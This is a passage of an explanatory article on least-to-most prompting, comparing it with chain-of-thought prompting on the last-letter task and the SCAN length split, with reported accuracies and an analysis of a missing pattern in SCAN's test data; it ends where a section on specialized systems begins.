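# Least-to-most prompting and tests of compositional generalization

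## What least-to-most prompting is and what it was meant to fix

Least-to-most prompting is a technique for getting a large language model to solve a problem in pieces. The model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with the earlier answers available at each step. Researchers at Google introduced the technique in 2022. It requires no training because it only changes the text sent to the model.

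Least-to-most prompting became known through one result on SCAN, a test of turning short English commands into sequences of actions. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) reported 99.7% accuracy on the hardest part of the test. Chain-of-thought prompting, the method they set out to improve, reached 16.2% with the same model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on code and text. Splitting the task may have added an ability that the model otherwise lacked. But the least-to-most prompt also contained examples of how to take a command apart, which the chain-of-thought prompt did not, and the gain may have come from that extra information. The result on its own is consistent with either explanation.

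### Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

Few-shot prompting means giving a model a few worked examples, called exemplars, followed by a new problem, with no training. For example, a few-shot prompt for translation could list three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word alone. In standard prompting, the exemplars show only questions and answers, and this tends to work poorly when a problem takes several steps.

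Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning steps to the exemplars in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated it with a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard exemplar gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought exemplar first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the standard exemplar, it answered 27. After the chain-of-thought exemplar, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

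The gains on harder problems were large. Eight exemplars of this kind raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. Small models gained nothing or got worse, and they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

Wei and colleagues also tested where the gain came from, and their checks are a useful model for asking the same about least-to-most prompting. On GSM8K, writing out steps raised the accuracy of LaMDA 137B, another Google model, from 6.5% to 14.3%. A longer output gives a model more computation, so to test whether that explained the gain, the researchers had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps. Accuracy was 6.4%. If the steps helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, they should work just as well after the answer. With the steps moved there, accuracy was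 6.1%, so the model benefited only when it wrote real steps before answering.

### Problems harder than the exemplars

None of this shows what happens when the new problem is harder than anything in the prompt. Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can carry out "jump twice" on first hearing it. Length generalization means solving problems that need more steps or longer outputs than any example shown, as when every example adds two numbers and the new problem has ten to add. The two often go together, because a long problem is usually a new combination of familiar steps. But a model could be capable of the first without the second. "Jump twice" is no longer than "walk twice", so a model could carry it out and still fail on a much longer command.

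Wei and colleagues claimed that chain-of-thought prompting produced some length generalization in sufficiently large models. They asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Every exemplar used a two-word name, while the test also included names of three and four words. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 540B solved nearly all the two-word names, 94.8% of the three-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM solved 59.6% of the three-word names and only 13.4% of the four-word names. Standard prompting failed on the longer names.

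So the claim was true but limited, since even the largest model scored more than thirty points lower on four-word names than on three-word names. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that the two-word version was a toy task, because the exemplars already gave the full solution and the model only had to repeat it with new letters. Zhou and colleagues, six of whom had also written the chain-of-thought paper, were less hopeful about the method. They described poor performance on problems harder than the exemplars as its key limitation and proposed least-to-most prompting as the remedy.

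### The procedure

Least-to-most prompting has a decomposition stage, in which the model lists the subproblems, and a solving stage, in which it answers them one by one. Each stage has its own exemplars, which stay the same from one problem to the next. As an algorithm:

1. Send the model the decomposition exemplars, followed by the problem. The model returns a list of *k* easier subproblems.
2. Add the original problem to the end of the list.
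3. Send the model the solving exemplars, followed by the first subproblem, and keep the answer.
4. For each remaining item on the list, send the solving exemplars again, then all the earlier subproblems with their answers, then the item itself. Keep the answer.
5. Return the answer to the last item, which is the original problem.

That makes one decomposition call and *k* + 1 solving calls, for a total of *k* + 2. For some tasks, the model's list already ends with the whole problem, so step 2 adds nothing and the total is one decomposition call plus one solving call for each item on the list.

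The model retains nothing between calls, so a person or a short script has to copy each answer into the next prompt, and the prompts get longer. If the model lists nine subproblems, the eleventh and last call contains nine questions with their answers, in addition to the exemplars and the original problem. A wrong early answer is also copied into every later prompt.

Zhou and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a word problem that asks how many times a girl can go down a slide before it closes. PromptHub's *Least-to-Most Prompting Guide* uses the same example. In the first call, the model receives the decomposition exemplars and the problem, and returns one intermediate question, "How long does each trip take?" The second call gives the model the solving exemplars followed by that question, and the model answers that each trip takes 5 minutes. The third call repeats the second prompt,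 adds the answer and ends with the original question, so the model only has to work out how many five-minute trips fit into the time left. Here *k* is 1, so the problem takes three calls.

A chain-of-thought solution to the same problem might well begin with the length of a trip too. Wei and colleagues listed the ability to break a multi-step problem into intermediate steps among the attractions of their method, so both methods use decomposition. In least-to-most prompting, the model commits to a list of subproblems before it solves any of them and then receives them one at a time, whereas in chain-of-thought prompting it works out each step as it goes, in a single output.

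The methods can be even more alike than this. Zhou and colleagues note that for some tasks the two stages can be combined, so that a single call to the model produces the whole solution. For the slide problem, the model would write both questions as a numbered list and then answer them in order. A user can also combine splitting the problem with writing out steps, because the solving exemplars can themselves contain chains of thought. "Least-to-most prompting" therefore covers procedures that differ considerably in how much computation they use and in what the model's context contains at each step, so a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version produced it.

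### Where the name comes from

Zhou and colleagues took the name from educational psychology, where, they say, it refers to a progressive sequence of prompts that helps a student learn a new skill. A "prompt" in that field is help from a teacher. *Least-to-Most Prompting*, a University of North Carolina training page on teaching toddlers with autism, describes how the teacher increases this help in steps. The child first gets a chance to act without help. If that fails, the teacher offers a little help, then more, and finally a prompt strong enough to ensure that the child completes the task. To teach a child to sit down at a desk, for example, the teacher might repeat the instruction using the child's name, then point to the desk, then guide the child by the shoulders.

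Zhou and colleagues cite a classroom study for the term, *A Comparison of Most-to-Least and Least-to-Most Prompting* (2008). In it, Libby, Weiss and colleagues taught children with autism to build Lego structures, starting with either the most help or the least. All the children learned when the teacher started with the most help, and they made fewer errors that way, but three learned faster when the teacher started with the least.

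The language-model technique shares little with the classroom technique beyond an orderly sequence. In the classroom, "least" refers to the amount of help, which rises while the task stays the same, but in Zhou and colleagues' procedure it refers to the difficulty of the subproblems, which build up to the full problem while the exemplars stay the same. A teacher also wants the child eventually to manage without prompts, whereas a language model is unchanged after working through a problem this way and needs the same exemplars for the next one.

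### Three changes at once

Replacing a chain-of-thought prompt with the full two-stage procedure changes three things together, and any of them might raise accuracy.

1. Extra exemplars. The decomposition stage brings exemplars that show how to take a problem apart, and a chain-of-thought prompt normally has no counterpart to them.
2. Separate calls. Each subproblem gets a call of its own, so the model never has to produce the whole solution in one output.
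3. Reuse of earlier answers. Each solving prompt contains the finished answers to the earlier subproblems, and the exemplars can show the model how to build on them.

The extra exemplars are the most obvious way that least-to-most prompting could give a model additional information. A person writes them with the task in mind, and they can amount to a description of how its problems are put together. Zhou and colleagues concede that such exemplars do not generalize well across domains. A prompt that shows how to split math word problems does not help a model split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so each new domain needs its own exemplars. Wei and colleagues found that the choice of exemplars can also decide whether chain-of-thought prompting works. In preliminary tests, two of them tried their best but could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list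 of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A low chain-of-thought score can thus reflect a weak prompt as easily as a weak method. If the exemplars explain the advantage of least-to-most prompting, a chain-of-thought prompt with equally informative exemplars should close most of the gap.

Separate calls could also help because the model answers a smaller question in each one and has less to keep track of. The single-pass version can be used to test this, since it keeps the written list of subproblems but not the separate calls. If the calls matter, it should do worse than the two-stage procedure with the same exemplars.

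Reuse is harder to identify as a difference, because chain-of-thought prompting already involves some. A model that writes its steps in one output can use the earlier steps when it writes the later ones. Least-to-most prompting adds a completed answer to a smaller version of the problem, along with exemplars that build on such an answer instead of starting from scratch. Zhou and colleagues stress this when they compare their method with a 2020 system by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which split a question into independent subquestions, answered them separately and then combined the results. In least-to-most prompting the order usually matters, because later subproblems depend on earlier answers. In the slide problem, for example, the length of one trip is needed to answer the final question.

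AI safety researchers also care which of these changes improves results, and they are most interested in the separate calls. In 2018, Paul Christiano and others proposed iterated amplification, a scheme for training models on questions too hard for a person to answer or judge unaided. The person splits the question into parts, gives the parts to copies of a model and combines their answers. Training then teaches the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with the improved model. The scheme relies on many small calls doing what one call cannot, and on somebody finding a good way to split the question. Least-to-most prompting leaves out the training, but it offers an easy way to test that premise. Small calls may also make a model easier to check. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that when models answered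 simpler subquestions in separate contexts, their stated reasoning reflected how they reached their answers much more faithfully than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning did. However, the decomposed approach kept only some of the accuracy gains that chain-of-thought prompting brings.

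## Joining the last letters of words

Zhou and colleagues first tried least-to-most prompting on the last-letter task, which Wei and colleagues had set with short names. The model must join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The test lists had up to twelve ordinary words, while no exemplar had more than three. Because the rule is the same at every length, the task is a fairly pure test of length generalization.

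Decomposition is also easy in this task. To split a list, the model only has to write out sublists that start at the first word and grow by one word each time. Zhou and colleagues report 100% accuracy at this with a prompt of one or two exemplars, so any difference between the methods must arise when the model solves the sublists.

### The two prompts

Both prompts had two solving exemplars, and both used the same two lists.

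| Exemplar | Chain-of-thought prompt | Least-to-most prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "think, machine" | Names k and e, then joins them into "ke" | Names k and e, then joins them into "ke" |
| "think, machine, learning" | Names k, e and g, then joins all three into "keg" | States that "think, machine" gives "ke", names g, then joins "ke" and "g" into "keg" |

The prompts differ only in how they treat the three-word list. The chain-of-thought exemplar starts again from "think" and rebuilds the whole answer, while the least-to-most exemplar extends the answer already found for the two-word list. Together, the two least-to-most exemplars form a recursive procedure. The two-word list is the base case, which the model solves directly, and the three-word list shows the recursive step, which uses the answer for one list to solve a list one word longer. Repeating that step solves a list of any length.

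For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the least-to-most procedure takes three solving calls, which return "mn", "mnw" and "mnwr". A twelve-word list takes eleven solving calls after the decomposition call. In each call after the first, the model copies the string from the previous call and adds one letter. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model names all twelve letters and then writes them as a single string.

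### Results on lists of four to twelve words

Zhou and colleagues took words at random from a list of about 10,000 common English words in Project Gutenberg books. They built 500 lists of each length and tested code-davinci-002 on them. The table gives the percentage of lists for which the whole answer was correct.

| Prompt | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
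| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain-of-thought, 2 exemplars | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, 8 exemplars | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most, 2 exemplars | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, 4 exemplars | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

With standard prompting, the model often output a single letter or repeated a word from the list. With two exemplars each, least-to-most prompting scored about 10 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on four-word lists and 42 points higher on twelve-word lists. A sample of 500 lists has a margin of error of about four points, so chance cannot explain a gap of that size.

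The choice of lists put the chain-of-thought prompt at a slight disadvantage. Since "think, machine" is the start of "think, machine, learning", the shorter exemplar adds little to the longer one. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried two unrelated lists as exemplars, which raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% on four-word lists but only from 31.8% to 33.6% on twelve-word lists.

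They then tested whether the chain-of-thought prompt did worse because it had too few exemplars. Increasing the number from two to eight raised its accuracy on twelve-word lists to 38.4%, about half the least-to-most score. They counted 573 tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) in the eight-exemplar prompt, compared with 123 in the least-to-most prompt.

These controls show that the amount of example text does not explain the gap. They provide less evidence about the effect of its content, because all eight chain-of-thought exemplars name the letters first and then join them all at once. Zhou and colleagues did not report a chain-of-thought prompt whose exemplars build the answer one letter at a time, from "k" to "ke" to "keg", within a single output. Such a prompt would have shown whether the model needed separate calls or only a better way of writing out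 the steps.

The advantage also depended on the model. With text-davinci-002, a related OpenAI model, chain-of-thought prompting solved 14% of the twelve-word lists and least-to-most prompting solved 66%. This test used four exemplars for each method and a smaller sample of 100 lists. The older code-davinci-001 solved 13.0% of the four-word lists with chain-of-thought prompting and 19.6% with least-to-most prompting, and almost none of the twelve-word lists with either.

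### How small errors add up

A simple calculation helps to explain why the gap widens. A list of *L* words needs *L* − 1 joins, since the first join combines two letters and each later join adds one. Suppose that each join succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the joins are independent, and that nothing else goes wrong. The whole answer is then correct with probability

accuracy = *p*^(*L* − 1), so *p* = accuracy^(1/(*L* − 1)).

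Four words require three joins, so the least-to-most score of 94.0% implies that *p* is the cube root of 0.940, or about 0.980. For twelve words, which require eleven joins, *p* is the eleventh root of 0.740, or about 0.973. The next table gives *p* for every length, using the prompts with two exemplars built on the same lists.

| Implied success rate per join | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
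|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.944 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| Least-to-most | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.973 |

The per-step rate for least-to-most prompting hardly changes between four words and twelve. If it had stayed at its four-word value, accuracy at twelve words would have been about 80%, close to the actual 74%. Most of the decline is therefore what one would expect from repeating a slightly unreliable step eleven times. The same compounding lowers accuracy far more on puzzles that take thousands of moves.

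Chain-of-thought prompting starts from a lower implied rate, and the rate falls further. If the rate had stayed at its four-word value, the method would have solved about 53% of the twelve-word lists, but it solved only 31.8%. Compounding therefore accounts for part of the loss, but joining also seems to get harder as the string gets longer. Most of the drop occurs by eight words, however, and the rate then stays close to 0.90.

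Least-to-most prompting helps only if the model can usually do the individual steps, and code-davinci-001 could not do them reliably enough. By the same calculation, its score of 19.6% on four-word lists implies that each join succeeded only about 58% of the time. At that rate, it would get fewer than one twelve-word list in 300 right.

This is a simplification. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the language model writes the whole string at once instead of performing eleven separate joins, so its *p* is only a convenient way to express the score. Joins may also differ in difficulty, and some errors have nothing to do with joining.

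### Right letters, wrong string

In all five chain-of-thought failures that Zhou and colleagues printed, the model named the last letter of every word correctly but made a mistake joining the letters. Given "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it named n, e, s and n, then wrote "ness". On a six-word list, it named t, e, y, s, y and s, then wrote "teyssy", swapping the last two letters. On a twelve-word list, it left out an e from the middle of the string.

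Zhou and colleagues examined 80 randomly chosen failures of least-to-most prompting with code-davinci-002, half on four-word lists and half on twelve-word lists. Some failures contained more than one error. They found 73 errors in joining letters: 50 dropped letters, 18 added letters and 5 cases of wrong order. The model named the wrong last letter only six times. In one typical failure, it had "dte", needed to add a "w", and returned "dte" again.

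Another eight errors came from the least-to-most exemplars. The model sometimes used the recursive step where it should have used the base case. On a list beginning "upper, unexpectedly", it treated "upper" as an already solved problem with the answer "er", and kept the extra e in its final answer. These errors disappeared when the prompt had four exemplars instead of two, because the model then had two examples of each kind of step.

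The printed least-to-most failures also show how reusing earlier answers can carry a mistake forward. On one six-word list, the model joined "eded" and "r" into "ededer". In the next call, it correctly added "k" to that string, which produced the wrong answer "edederk". The procedure doesn't check earlier answers, so one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

Tokens may be part of the explanation. A token often covers several letters, and a common word can be a single token. A string such as "dte" might be one token or several, and adding a "w" could change where the divisions fall. The model then cannot just repeat its existing tokens and add one more. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility for a close variant of the task in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. In one experiment they asked for spaces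 between the letters to avoid the problem, but they did not also run it without the spaces, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

Models may also drift towards familiar spellings. "Ness" is a common English ending. In another failure, the model turned a string that should have ended in "eest" into one ending in "east", although no word on the list ended in "a". Other failures, such as "rnnn" for "rnny", do not fit this pattern. Both explanations are interpretations of a few examples, and Zhou and colleagues did not test either of them.

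A likely reason least-to-most prompting did better is that the model adds only one letter at a time, so it doesn't have to track its position in a long list of letters, as it would when writing a twelve-letter string in one go. Tokenization alone would not explain the difference. Shifting token boundaries should cause the most trouble when the model copies and extends multi-letter strings, as it does in least-to-most prompting, whereas with chain-of-thought prompting it starts from single letters.

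### A running answer in a single output

If building the answer gradually is what helps, it should also help without a separate call for each word. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Code Prompting*, came close to testing this on GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked the model to write a short Python program for the task, which built the result in a string one letter at a time. The model then followed this program on each list, writing out the intermediate values in a single output. The researchers used 500 lists at each of three lengths.

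| Method (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 71.0 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, 2 exemplars | 94.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 |
| Model follows its own program | 97.2 | 85.4 | 75.6 |
| Python runs the program | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Hu and colleagues argue that joining all the letters in one step becomes too hard as the list grows, while adding one letter to a stored string stays equally easy at any length. The printed failures suggest the same explanation. At twelve words, following the program nearly doubled the chain-of-thought score to 75.6%, very close to the 74.0% that Zhou and colleagues got from eleven separate solving calls.

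The comparison is not exact, because Hu and colleagues used a different model and different words, and a program gives more precise instructions than two exemplars in English. But the two models did about equally badly on twelve-word lists with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so the newer model was not simply much better at the task. This evidence suggests that, of the three changes least-to-most prompting makes, reusing earlier answers helps more than making separate calls. A later method that used one detailed prompt reached 100% on the task.

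The last row of the table shows how artificial the task is. Anyone who needed to join last letters would have the model write a program and then run it. The task is useful as a test because its correct answers are known and its length is easy to vary.

### Longer lists on GPT-4-Turbo

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, extended the task to lists of up to 20 words and used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. They tested whether chain-of-thought exemplars teach a model a general procedure, as advocates of chain-of-thought prompting had suggested. If so, a model that can follow the procedure for three words should also be able to follow it for 20. Their exemplars used lists of one, two and three words, and they tested 40 lists at each length from 1 to 20.

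Chain-of-thought prompting greatly improved accuracy on short lists, but the benefit shrank as the lists grew, until it was no more accurate than asking for the answer directly. Over all 800 lists, GPT-4-Turbo scored 10.0% when asked directly and 51.1% with the chain-of-thought exemplars. It scored 52.5% with no exemplars and only the instruction to think step by step, and 48.2% even with exemplars whose reasoning was wrong.

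In Hu and colleagues' tests, two exemplars raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on twelve-word lists from 2.8% to 39.8%. Stechly and colleagues, however, found no overall benefit from exemplars on GPT-4-Turbo. The stronger model could apparently already produce a suitable procedure without them, and standard chain-of-thought exemplars did not make it more reliable on long lists.

Harder versions of the rule lowered the scores further. With chain-of-thought exemplars, GPT-4-Turbo scored 27.0% when it had to join the last vowel of each word, and 26.0% when the letter it had to take depended on the word's place in the list, so that it needed letter 1 from word 1, letter 2 from word 2 and so on. Picking the wrong letter was almost never the problem in the original task, but it evidently can become one when the rule is less familiar.

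The wrong answers on the original task resembled those from code-davinci-002. With chain-of-thought prompting, answers stayed close to the correct string even on long lists, as measured by the number of single-letter changes needed to fix them. They contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or the wrong number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the exemplars taught the model what an answer should look like but not how to produce one. But the same pattern would appear if the model followed the right procedure and occasionally made mistakes while writing out a long string.

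Stechly and colleagues argue against that second reading with an arithmetic test, in which the model simplifies nested expressions such as 3/(9−(5+(1))) whose intermediate results are all single digits. Only 118 one-step problems can arise, and GPT-4-Turbo and four other models answered every one correctly. Yet with chain-of-thought exemplars, GPT-4-Turbo solved only 50.4% of expressions with 1 to 29 operations. They conclude that accumulating errors cannot be the cause, at least on this task, and that the model must have failed to learn the procedure.

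The test does not fully support that conclusion, because a perfect score on one part of a step does not show that the whole step is reliable. In a long expression, the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly, and the 118 short problems involve neither. If those parts of a step succeeded 97% of the time, the model would get only about 41% of 29-step expressions right, even with perfect arithmetic. Similarly, in the letter task, code-davinci-002 could name last letters almost perfectly but still failed most of the twelve-word lists.

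A third task in the same paper suggests that accuracy depends on more than the number of steps. Stechly and colleagues asked whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people each flip it or leave it alone. With chain-of-thought exemplars, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached about 30 steps. The answer is always yes or no, and the model only has to count the flips, whereas in the letter task the string it must reproduce grows with every word.

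Stechly and colleagues found limits to chain-of-thought prompting, but they did not test least-to-most prompting, so their results don't show whether it would have kept its advantage on the stronger model.

### Later models

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting on a later model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, using a variant of the task that asks for the letter at a given position in each word. They also tested their own method, which splits a list into several shorter lists, splits those again if necessary, and merges the answers. To make the amount of computation comparable, they gave the first two methods several attempts at each problem and had the model choose the most consistent answer.

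Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' recursive method began to outperform least-to-most prompting at a list length somewhere between 20 and 50 words. For shorter lists, the extra splitting and merging brought no benefit. They also prove that, in general, splitting can help only if the model is more likely to split the problem and merge the answers correctly than to solve the whole problem directly, which fits this result. Their least-to-most prompt was a single template containing the exemplars and the full problem, so they seem to have used the single-pass version. If so, their results cannot show what separate calls would add.

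Small models still often fail at the original task. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on lists of two to ten words. Accuracy ranged from 11.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81.0% for LLaMA3-8B. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 67.5% with its long reasoning mode switched off.

The exemplars in these tests extended the answer word by word, much as in least-to-most prompting, but within one output. Li and colleagues took this format from the models' own most frequent responses, so by then small models already tended to build the answer in the way that Zhou and colleagues had to demonstrate in 2022. The models still scored low, so a good format was not enough to make them reliable.

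Li and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, pushed the models towards wrong continuations even when the models also represented the right one. Switching off a suitable head at the points where errors occurred raised LLaMA3-8B's score on the letter task from 81.0% to 90.7%. This suggests that some failures occur when the model has the correct next step available, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it never learned the procedure.

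No one seems to have published a rerun of the original task on the strongest models of 2026. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) provides the closest evidence, with results for GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a different letter task, looking up an item in a sequence. All three scored above 88% on sequences of 32 items and above 65% on sequences of 100. Those sequences are far longer than any list in the 2022 experiments, although accuracy declined with length.

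Reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before answering without being shown how, can also get around the problem with tokens. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on individual characters, reports that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 consistently did better than earlier models from the same developers because they spelled words out character by character while reasoning. A model that does this without being told to has much less need for a prompt that tells it to add one letter at a time.

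## The SCAN commands and the length test

SCAN tests compositional generalization as well as length because, unlike the last-letter task, it has several rules that apply to one another's results. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) paired each command with exactly one sequence of actions to test whether a neural network trained on many such pairs could handle new commands made from the same words.

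### The commands and their meanings

SCAN uses 13 words and six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

| Words | Meaning | Example | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk, look, run, jump | Do the action once | look | LOOK |
| left, right | Turn once, then act | look right | RTURN LOOK |
| opposite | Turn twice, then act | look opposite right | RTURN RTURN LOOK |
| around | Turn and act, four times over | look around right | RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK |
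| twice, thrice | Repeat the phrase before it | look right twice | RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK |
| and | Do the first part, then the second | look and walk | LOOK WALK |
| after | Do the second part, then the first | look after walk | WALK LOOK |

The remaining word, "turn", adds no action of its own, so "turn left" is just LTURN and "turn around left" is four LTURNs.

The command "look around right thrice and walk" translates to RTURN LOOK twelve times followed by WALK, or 25 actions. "Look around right" gives RTURN LOOK four times, which is 8 actions. "Thrice" repeats that sequence for a total of 24 actions, and "and walk" adds one WALK at the end. The order of these steps matters because "thrice" applies to all of "look around right", not only to "right".

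The SCAN grammar has 34 phrases without a repetition word: four verbs alone, ten phrases with a plain direction, ten with "opposite" and ten with "around". Each can stand as it is or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910. The longest outputs have 48 actions, such as the output for "jump around left thrice and run around right thrice".

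### The splits and the 2018 results

A split divides a dataset into training and test parts. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation, to read a command word by word and write out the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations, with five training runs each, on a random split and on splits that held back a new verb or the longest outputs. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) added splits that held back a template, such as any verb followed by "around right", and used the configuration that had done best overall in the earlier experiments. The table gives that configuration's score for the template split and the best score of any configuration for the other splits.

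| Split | Commands kept for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| New primitive | All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |
| New template | All with a verb followed by "around right" | 2.5% |
| Length | All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But most of the test commands were new pairings of phrases the network had already seen.

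In the "jump" split, the training set included the command "jump" only on its own, repeated many times, along with every combination of the other verbs. Almost no network could then carry out "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best network scored 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appears only in the output of "jump".

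Loula and colleagues found a similar contrast. When training included "around right" with the other three verbs, the network produced the correct actions for "jump around right" 98.4% of the time, and training on the phrase with just one other verb was nearly enough. So the network could apply a familiar pattern to another verb but could not infer "around right" from "around left" and the other uses of "right".

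The length split has 16,990 training commands and 3,920 test commands, with test outputs of 24 to 48 actions. The grammar produces no outputs of exactly 23 actions. The configuration that performed best overall scored only 13.8% on this split.

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from examples. The training data illustrated every word in the test, and a rule such as "do *x* twice means do *x*, then *x*" works for any *x*, however long. A learner that had the rule should therefore succeed immediately on every command, but the networks improved gradually. With 8 training examples that combined "jump" with other words, the best network reached 38.3% accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands, and with 32 examples it reached 88.4%. Some errors were also hard to explain if the networks were following rules. One network correctly carried out "jump right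 and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Later work weakened parts of this case. *Jump to Better Conclusions*, a reply from 2018, reported that well-tuned networks did generalize to some degree on SCAN, and that simple ones could do well on a new primitive. It also argued that this was partly because SCAN places few constraints on the order of outputs, so a good score is weak evidence of composition. The "jump" split, however, may have been unfair to the networks, since it gives them only three verbs from which to learn how verbs behave. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), Patel and colleagues added more verbs in 2022 and found that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, then scored close to 100%.

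### The pattern missing from the length test

The length split has a more specific flaw, which Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) described in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. "Look around right thrice" alone needs 24 actions, which is over the training limit of 22, so no training command contains "walk", "look", "run" or "jump" followed by "around left thrice" or "around right thrice". Newman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the test commands contain this pattern. This matches the grammar, in which 8 of the 102 phrases fit the pattern and 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands (80.2%) include at least one of them.

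A network that handled length perfectly but failed on every command with the missing pattern would therefore score 19.8%, very close to the best score in 2018. The flaw may also explain why accuracy fell sharply between outputs of 25 and 26 actions, which Lake and Baroni found striking. More than half of the 25-action commands lack the pattern, but every 26-action command contains it.

The training data leave the meaning of the pattern ambiguous. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, point out that a model could apply "thrice" to "right" before applying "around". "Jump around right thrice" would then mean three right turns and a jump, repeated four times, for 16 actions instead of 24. A model that reads the command this way can still get every training command right. "Turn around right thrice", which is short enough to be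 in training, gives twelve turns on either reading. To choose correctly, a learner has to assume that "thrice" works like "twice", which appears after "around right" in training. People would probably make that assumption, but making it is a different skill from producing longer outputs.

To separate the two, Newman and colleagues made ten new splits with higher limits on the length of training outputs, so that training included some commands with the pattern. A second obstacle is that a network normally ends its output by producing an end marker, and one that has only seen short outputs tends to stop too early. They therefore trained some networks without the marker and supplied the correct length at test time.

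Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, used the same splits to test transformers that track the distance between words or actions instead of their absolute positions. These models had to predict where their output should end. The table shows results for six of the limits, with their best design in the last row.

| Longest output in training | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 32 | 40 |
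|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training commands with the pattern | 0 | 8 | 200 | 712 | 2,440 | 3,016 |
| Recurrent network | 16% | 8% | 26% | 61% | 67% | 85% |
| Recurrent network, no end marker, length supplied | 61% | 57% | 54% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer with relative positions | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The transformer's results are the most informative. At limits of 22 and 24, its scores almost exactly matched the share of test commands without the pattern, 19.8% and 12.5%, so it evidently solved nearly all of those commands and almost none of the others. Once training contained several hundred examples of the pattern, it solved everything, including outputs of 48 actions, so length was no longer the obstacle for this model. Without such examples, it could not interpret a combination of familiar words that it had never seen together, and Csordás and colleagues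 draw the same conclusion. Lake and Baroni's criticism still holds in that narrower form.

The supplied length is part of the answer, so the 61% in the third row is a weaker counterexample than it looks. To reach that score, a network must solve about half of the commands with the missing pattern. But a network that read "thrice" as "twice" could keep repeating the same turns and actions until it reached the required length. Newman and colleagues observed that their network did succeed by repeating its last few actions when necessary.

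The flaw still affects how researchers interpret scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) trained models on the original length split and treats their drop in accuracy above 26 actions as a sign that longer outputs are harder to compose. Some decline would be expected even if length made no difference, because 45% of the test commands with 24 to 26 actions don't contain the missing pattern, compared with 4% of those with 27 to 30.

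### Specialized systems and what they started with

Several systems had solved the length split before Zhou and colleagues did so by prompting. Each started with some knowledge of how the commands might be put together.

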